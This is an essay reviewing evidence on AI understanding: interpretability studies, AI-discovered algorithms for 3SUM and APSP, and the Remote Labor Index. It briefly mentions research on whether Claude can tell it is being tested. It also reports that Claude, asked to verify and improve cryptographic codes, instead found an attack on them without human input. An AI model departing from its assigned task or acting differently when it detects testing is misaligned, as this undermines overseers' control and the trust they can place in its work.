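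Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Li and colleagues had trained their probes to predict the wrong property. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than its colour. The same internal signal therefore means "black" on one turn and "white" on the next, so a linear probe trained on colours gets contradictory examples. When Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with at most 75% using the colour labels.

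This also made editing simpler. Each label corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a single list of numbers to the activations at each layer. Flipping a disc led to an average of 0.10 errors per board, about the same as with the earlier method, and removing a disc led to an average of 0.02.

The linear probe's success answers the comparison with jet streams well, because such a probe can assemble very little itself. The successful edits answer it better, because they show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work by training seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves. They concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

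### One board or many local rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that the network appears to compute the state of the board using many separate rules, each covering a small area. One rule is roughly that if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. This is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and later layers then have to correct the mistake.

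The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 arrangements of discs in a line that make a move legal. In three of the network's layers, Lin and colleagues found single neurons that detected 75% of these arrangements almost perfectly, though the same neuron often detected several of them. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves the players had made, which is a useful shortcut because corner squares are rarely legal early in a game.

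On this evidence, the network's skill comes from a large collection of rules of thumb, even though a short program would always play legally. Lin and colleagues called their work an interim report and could not rule out that the network also contains a compact method. They also noted that its 25 million parameters may be far more than the task needs, which leaves room for many special rules.

People commenting on the report pointed out that a conventional program can update the board after each of up to 60 moves, but this network has only eight layers to do everything and can't feed its finished board back in when it reads the next move. They argued that a fast method that checks many squares at once may look like a collection of local rules even if it is based on a simple principle.

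The rules mostly work out the state of the board, so they don't show that the network lacks a representation of it. There is better evidence for shortcuts that bypass the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and that this became more common towards the end. By then few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a rough rule often suffices. But editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed its predicted moves correctly, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network appears to use both the board and the shortcuts.

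How much the network relies on each also depends on the training games. Li and colleagues trained another network on about 110,000 games between expert players instead of 20 million random ones. It chose illegal moves 5% of the time, and the best probe of its board had an error rate of 9.4%. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites the taxi researchers' finding that a network of this kind may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board.

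Cao and colleagues looked for the rules of the game inside the network trained on random games. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from each of three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and making a move that only the opponent could make. Cao and colleagues also found that illegal moves affected how far the activations shifted from one move to the next. A detector based on these shifts, which needed no labelled examples, ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time. They have not yet tested by intervention whether the network uses these signals.

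### Three kinds of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz use such findings to argue that language models can have three kinds of understanding. They take understanding to mean seeing connections, and the three kinds differ in what the model connects.

Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. One example is a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, like "mine" in the Othello network. Large models seem to have more features than neurons, so the features overlap. The researchers separated them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations by combining a few features from a very long list.

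One feature became active when a text in any of several languages named or described the Golden Gate Bridge, and also when Claude was given a picture of it. The feature was strongly active only for this bridge, which suggests that it did not represent bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its own physical form, Claude replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

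The intervention shows that the feature can affect what Claude writes. It is weaker evidence about how Claude normally uses the feature, because an activation that strong never occurs in ordinary use. Researchers also dispute how reliably sparse autoencoders find a model's real features, since some of the features they find may be statistical artefacts.

A model has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects concepts into facts, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco, and updates them when things change. The main experiment on this kind of understanding studied the Othello network. Beckmann and Queloz caution that an Othello board, with 64 squares and no hidden information, is far simpler than the world.

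Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. Their example is one of the small networks that learned clock arithmetic, in this case with 113 hours instead of 12. On this clock, 55 + 71 = 126, which wraps round to 13. The network had seen only examples of such sums. Nanda and others examined its weights in 2023 and found that it turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles. For every possible answer c, it calculates

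score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where a and b are the numbers to add and k is how many times faster the angle turns on each of several circles. The right answer scores 1 on every circle. The network uses five circles, but two are enough to show why it needs more than one. Suppose k is 1 on the first and 50 on the second:

| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | First circle | Second circle | Total |
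|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 12 | 0.998 | −0.935 | 0.063 |
| 65 | −0.969 | 0.998 | 0.030 |
| 11 | 0.994 | 0.750 | 1.744 |

The first circle hardly separates 13 from 12, and the second hardly separates 13 from 65, but together they distinguish 13 from both. The number 11 is still fairly close to 13, and adding more circles widens the gap.

To test this explanation, the researchers removed the components that made up the rule to see how the network did with memorised answers alone, then kept only those components to see how it did with the rule alone. These tests let them track both methods through training. This is about as close as any experiment has come to finding EQUATION inside a network. However, the rule covers only one kind of sum, and the network can't learn a different rule without more training.

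### Many mechanisms at once

Large models seldom work this neatly. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, some of which would count as understanding while others are shortcuts. Claude 3.5, for example, adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate that the answer is around 92 with separate calculations that it ends in 5 and that its last two digits are 95.

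A model that has a good method can still make mistakes because other mechanisms also affect its answers. In research on syllogisms, a model had one mechanism that followed the logical form of an argument and others that responded to whether the content was plausible. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being vegetations and institutions than one about apples being fruits. A tester who saw only the wrong answers might conclude that the model couldn't follow the logic.

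Researchers have also tried to separate memorisation from general methods across a whole model. Merullo and others looked for weights that affect predictions on many kinds of text, and for weights that matter only in a few cases. When they removed the second group, the model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given. This fits the idea that the same model contains both memorised answers and general methods.

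Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a wide range of right answers can't establish how a model reached them. People also use shortcuts, but they can notice a conflict and look for a simpler principle that explains more. According to Beckmann and Queloz, language models have little of this central control, so several bad methods may outweigh a good one. A researcher who finds a good method inside a model still has to find out how often it determines the answer.

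### The same picture from two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that large models may be disorganised in a deeper way. They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so the researchers could see its behaviour for every possible input at once. They could also draw each neuron's contribution as a picture.

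The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. They chose their favourites, and the site made small random changes to the networks behind those pictures to produce the next generation. The second network had the same arrangement of layers and produced an identical-looking picture, but the researchers trained it to copy the skull with gradient descent, the standard method for training language models.

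The two networks were very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, the left-right symmetry of the skull appeared in the early layers, and mostly the same connections produced both halves. In the trained network, the symmetry appeared only in the final output. Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time. Changing some weights in the Picbreeder network widened the mouth or made the skull wink, while every change in the trained network distorted the picture in a way that had no clear meaning.

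They call the second kind of interior a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because several unconnected parts do the job of one, and entangled because changing one thing also changes unrelated things. They suggest that this could make a large model worse at handling unfamiliar cases, producing new ideas and continuing to learn. They report one possible sign of it in GPT-3, which could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They tried each question only three times and accept that such mistakes become rarer or disappear in larger models, but they argue that the interior might be no better organised even when the mistakes are gone.

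The skulls are strong evidence that networks with identical outputs can have different internal structures, but they are much weaker evidence about language models. The trained network was fitted to every pixel of one picture, so representing the symmetry had no benefit, whereas a language model often has to process text that was not in its training data. Changing a single weight is also a poor substitute for further training, which adjusts many weights together to reduce errors. In the clock-arithmetic network, gradient descent produced a compact rule when training penalised large weights. Kumar and colleagues agree that gradient descent does not always have to produce a fractured internal structure.

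In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) counts a system as understanding something if it has an internal model that tracks real patterns, connects reliably to the thing itself and supports good predictions. He thinks neural networks often meet this definition, but that their understanding is fragmented, with each piece reliable in its own area and few pieces joined by general principles. The Othello network's local rules fit this description well, so on his account the network has a limited understanding of the game.

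### Large models in 2026

Machine Herald's *Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders Turn Claude's Internal Activations Into Readable Text* (2026) reports that in May, Kit Fraser-Taliente, Subhash Kantamneni and others at Anthropic published a method for describing Claude's activations in plain English. Such a method could reveal properties that nobody was looking for, whereas a probe can find only a property that someone has thought to label. But a fluent description can be wrong, so researchers need to check it with interventions, as they would a probe's results.

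In July 2026, Anthropic published a study of which internal representations Claude can use deliberately. According to the summary relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing. If so, Claude's account of how it solved a problem could be sincere and still leave out most of the processing involved.

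Intervening on large models is still partly trial and error, because strengthening a feature doesn't always change the model's behaviour. In preliminary work, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether strengthening it will have an effect. This matters for claims about understanding because a feature can respond to a concept without affecting what the model does, like the unused board in the one-layer Othello network.

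Internal evidence is most useful when behaviour has more than one explanation. It showed that the random-walk taxi network had an accurate map, and that a model solving false-belief stories was using components that also respond to out-of-date photographs. In both cases, the researchers knew what to look for and could check the network's answers against the true location of the taxi or the true contents of the story. For a claim such as "this model understands contract law", nobody can write down the correct internal state to train a probe on, and researchers can tell whether an intervention has worked only by seeing how the model's answers change.

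Partly for such reasons, some researchers have stopped trying to work out everything a network does. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that his team at Google DeepMind now judges its methods by whether they help with measurable tasks on current models. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet can tell that it is being tested, where adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

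## Results on unsolved problems and paid work

Researchers can seldom say what the inside of a large model should look like, so they still rely heavily on its output. Most tests of that output use questions with known answers, which may have leaked into the training data. Unsolved problems avoid this contamination because nobody has written a solution for the model to copy. AI systems solved several famous ones in 2026.

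### Two hypotheses about computing time

In the 3SUM problem, a program has to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to 0. For the list −7, −2, 1, 4, 9 the answer is yes, because −7 − 2 + 9 = 0. Each pair of numbers leaves only one possible value for the third, so a program can solve the problem in about n² steps. In the all-pairs shortest paths problem, or APSP, a program has to find the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of n points. The textbook method takes about n³ steps.

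Decades of work had sped up both methods only slightly. Computer scientists came to assume that no method could reduce the exponent 2 or 3 by any fixed amount. They called these assumptions the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, and used them as evidence that many other problems had no faster solution.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) proved both hypotheses false in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, using an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. The table gives the new running times for whole-number inputs. Exact Triangle is the problem of deciding whether a network with a number on each connection contains a triangle whose three numbers add up to 0. Both 3SUM and APSP can be converted into it.

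| Problem | Textbook method | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 |
| Exact Triangle | n³ | n^2.9983 |

For a list of a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the new 3SUM exponent by itself would save less than 2% of the steps. The algorithm also has an enormous fixed overhead, which makes it slower in practice. Its importance is theoretical, since the hypotheses ruled out any saving of this kind. Dozens of related problems, such as comparing two tree-shaped structures or packing a knapsack, now have faster algorithms too.

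### The algorithm

Claude's new algorithm speeds up a step in matrix multiplication. Let X be a table of numbers with N rows and D columns, and Y a table with D rows and N columns, where N is far larger than D. Each entry of the product XY is the sum of D products of pairs of numbers. Suppose we want only N²/√D of the N² entries. Computing them one at a time takes about N²√D multiplications, and computing the whole product takes at least N² steps. Claude's algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, which is fewer than the number of entries in the full product.

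Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, give a short account of why this is possible. In the smallest case, an entry has the form p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. Set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂. Then, whatever values x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and y₃ have,

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ = Σ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

where the sum runs over j = 1, 2 and 3. For example, let the p's be 2 and 3 and the q's 4 and 5, so that the entry is 8 + 15 = 23. If x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and every y is 1, the six products in the sum are 15, 0, 24, −1, −8 and 2. They add up to 32, and subtracting 3 × 3 = 9 gives 23.

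The rule uses seven multiplications to compute an entry instead of two, but six of the seven products can be reused for other entries. The x's and y's can be chosen freely, and Karingula and Lovett choose them so that each of the six products in the sum helps to compute at least 81 entries. Only the subtracted product is used for a single entry. Computing every entry therefore takes at most 1 + 6/81, or about 1.07, multiplications per entry. The algorithm applies the rule repeatedly to blocks of larger tables and skips every product that isn't used to compute a wanted entry.

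### What Claude and the two authors did

Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that the discovery came about while an Anthropic employee was using one of the company's internal models to study unsolved questions in cryptography. The employee had asked Claude to verify and improve codes whose security depends on the difficulty of a problem related to Exact Triangle. Claude instead found an algorithm that undermines these codes, first for typical inputs and then for all inputs. The session produced 16 million tokens without human input.

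Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two authors in September 2026. The version in their paper is essentially the same, with a different presentation and different numerical settings. Claude had also found its own way to convert Exact Triangle into the matrix problem, but the authors used already published conversions. They also built a stronger version, which prepares the two tables in advance and then quickly returns any entry on request, and used it to refute three more conjectures. They left out some slightly faster algorithms, generated with Claude during the project, because these were much more complicated.

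Once the paper was complete, an Anthropic model checked its main results in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before.

### Copying, guessing and recombining

Claude probably did not retrieve this result from its training data. In February 2026, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, including Vassilevska Williams, still called the 3SUM hypothesis a "long-standing barrier" in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*. A forgotten paper could contain the answer to a problem that everyone thinks is open, but that is unlikely for a question that specialists had worked on for decades.

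Guessing doesn't explain these results either. Someone could correctly guess that a hypothesis is false, but a proof has to be right at every step. The shortcuts that worked on comprehension benchmarks, such as choosing the answer with "not" in it, have no equivalent in writing a proof.

The ingredients, however, were all available. The identity dates from 1981, the matrix method built on it from 1982, and other researchers had published the conversions from 3SUM and APSP. The discovery recombined things Claude had read, as much human mathematics does, but the combination was hard to find. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Claude had to pick an identity with the right properties and work out that skipping the unwanted products would save enough work, which a system that only reproduced familiar arguments would have had no reason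 to do.

The same reasoning applies to two even better-known results from November 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that Anthropic and OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which means that the permanent, unlike the similar-looking determinant, has no efficient formula using addition and multiplication. In the same month, mathematicians had a proof, made with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

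### Failed attempts, search and neighbouring problems

Solved problems alone don't give a success rate, which also depends on the number of failures. A model with a 1% chance of solving any given open problem would solve five out of 500 on average, and a model with a 50% chance would solve five out of ten. A headline about five solutions could describe either model. Alman and Vassilevska Williams don't report how many other problems the employee tried or how those attempts ended. Failures on other problems would affect how much one could rely on the model with the next problem, though they would not make this proof a fluke. OpenAI's finding that its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76 doesn't give a success rate either.

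It is also unclear how much of the work was search. Sixteen million tokens is roughly 12 million words, enough to try and abandon many ideas. This approach suits mathematics because a model can often detect that an idea has failed by testing a small case or looking for a gap in the argument. Lean can do part of this checking automatically. The Lean check of the 3SUM paper came after the discovery, but the published account doesn't specify what tools Claude had during the original session.

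Mathematicians also search and check, so these methods don't in themselves count against understanding. On an ability-based account, a system that reliably finds proofs by trying many ideas has the ability, at least in subjects where it can check its own work. Someone with a model-based account would want to know what guided the search. A program that tried combinations of identities at random would have a far weaker claim to understanding than one that could predict which identities were promising, even if both produced the same proof.

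One proof also doesn't show how well the model would do on related questions. Nobody knows whether the new ideas help with finding four numbers that add up to 0, or three points that lie on a line, so failing on those problems would be little evidence that the model lacked understanding. A better test would be 3XOR, where the task is to find three strings of bits that together have an even number of 1s in every position. Alman and Vassilevska Williams found that the same approach works for 3XOR, although no one knows how to convert 3XOR into 3SUM. An experimenter could give a model the 3SUM algorithm, without access to the paper, and ask it to adapt the algorithm to 3XOR and explain what goes wrong with four numbers. Success would be good evidence that the model had identified which features of the method matter.

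### The Remote Labor Index

Paid work is usually less profound than an open problem, but it tests a wider range of skills. The Remote Labor Index, introduced in October 2025 (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*), measures how often an AI agent can complete a freelance project as well as a professional did. An agent here is a model that can use software and work through many steps by itself.

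The index has 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. Most came from freelancers who sold the researchers samples of past work. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took over 100 hours. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private to prevent contamination.

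Three trained evaluators compare each piece of the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but an agent could satisfy one and still produce work no client would pay for.

The best of the six agents in the original study, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the 240 projects, or about six. GPT-5 managed 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. When Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3%, which would be nearly 100 projects. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

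The failures in 2025 show what this kind of test adds to a set of questions. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing or incomplete parts in 36%, unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%, and some work had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one picture to the next. A question about the back of a house would test one fact, but drawings of a house have to agree with each other, and nobody tells the agent which details to check. The agent also has to infer requirements that the brief omits because a professional would take them for granted, and notice its own mistakes before the client does.

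A low score can have causes other than misunderstanding the job. A corrupted file, for example, may reflect trouble with software. GPT-5 succeeded twice as often when it typed commands as when it had to operate a computer screen (1.7% against 0.8%), though the difference is only about two projects. High scores are also ambiguous, because several of the early successes were logos and sound effects, which an agent can produce with a specialised generator and little grasp of the client's business. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients or belonging to a team, where misunderstandings might be more obvious.

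The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is too large to be explained by a few lucky projects, and memorised answers are an unlikely cause because the test set is private. Yet Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects, in the same month that AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The systems that prove theorems are often internal models, so this doesn't compare the same model on both tasks. Still, the contrast suggests that an AI system's ability in mathematics is a poor guide to its ability in ordinary work, whereas a human mathematician of that calibre could probably learn to draw a consistent floor plan.

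### The Fields medallists' statement

Many mathematicians object to treating solved problems as the measure of progress. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). A week earlier, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, AI had solved one of the subject's biggest open problems. The medallists accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but they complain that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and that AI companies have made it the goal.

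The medallists explain that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would discuss and simplify it, often for years, until a student could learn it from a textbook. Companies now rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or properly crediting earlier work. The medallists also worry about students, who develop their skills by working on problems that a machine may soon solve for them.

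The medallists are discussing the aims of mathematics and human understanding, and they take no position on what a model understands. Neither kind of understanding requires the other, since a model might understand its proof perfectly while no person learns anything from it, and a blind search might find a proof that teaches mathematicians a great deal.

Their argument does apply indirectly to machines. If a solution was a reliable sign of insight only because people could not find one without it, it may not be a reliable sign in a system that works differently. Similarly, a high bar exam score meant less for GPT-4 than for a law student. This is a reason to look for further evidence, but it doesn't show that the system lacks insight.

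Mathematicians disagree about what to do next. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that mathematicians give academic credit for a "motivated explanation", as they have long done for a new proof. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that answers without understanding are less useful than they seem, because people who lack understanding can't work out which questions to ask. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of mathematical understanding have always changed. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians will likewise interpret AI proofs together.

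The 3SUM result has already gone through part of the process the medallists describe. Two specialists rewrote Claude's algorithm so that non-experts could follow it. Karingula and Lovett published their simpler proof later the same month. They used a large group of AI agents to look for simplifications, evaluated the arguments the agents proposed, and used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex to check calculations and refine the proof.
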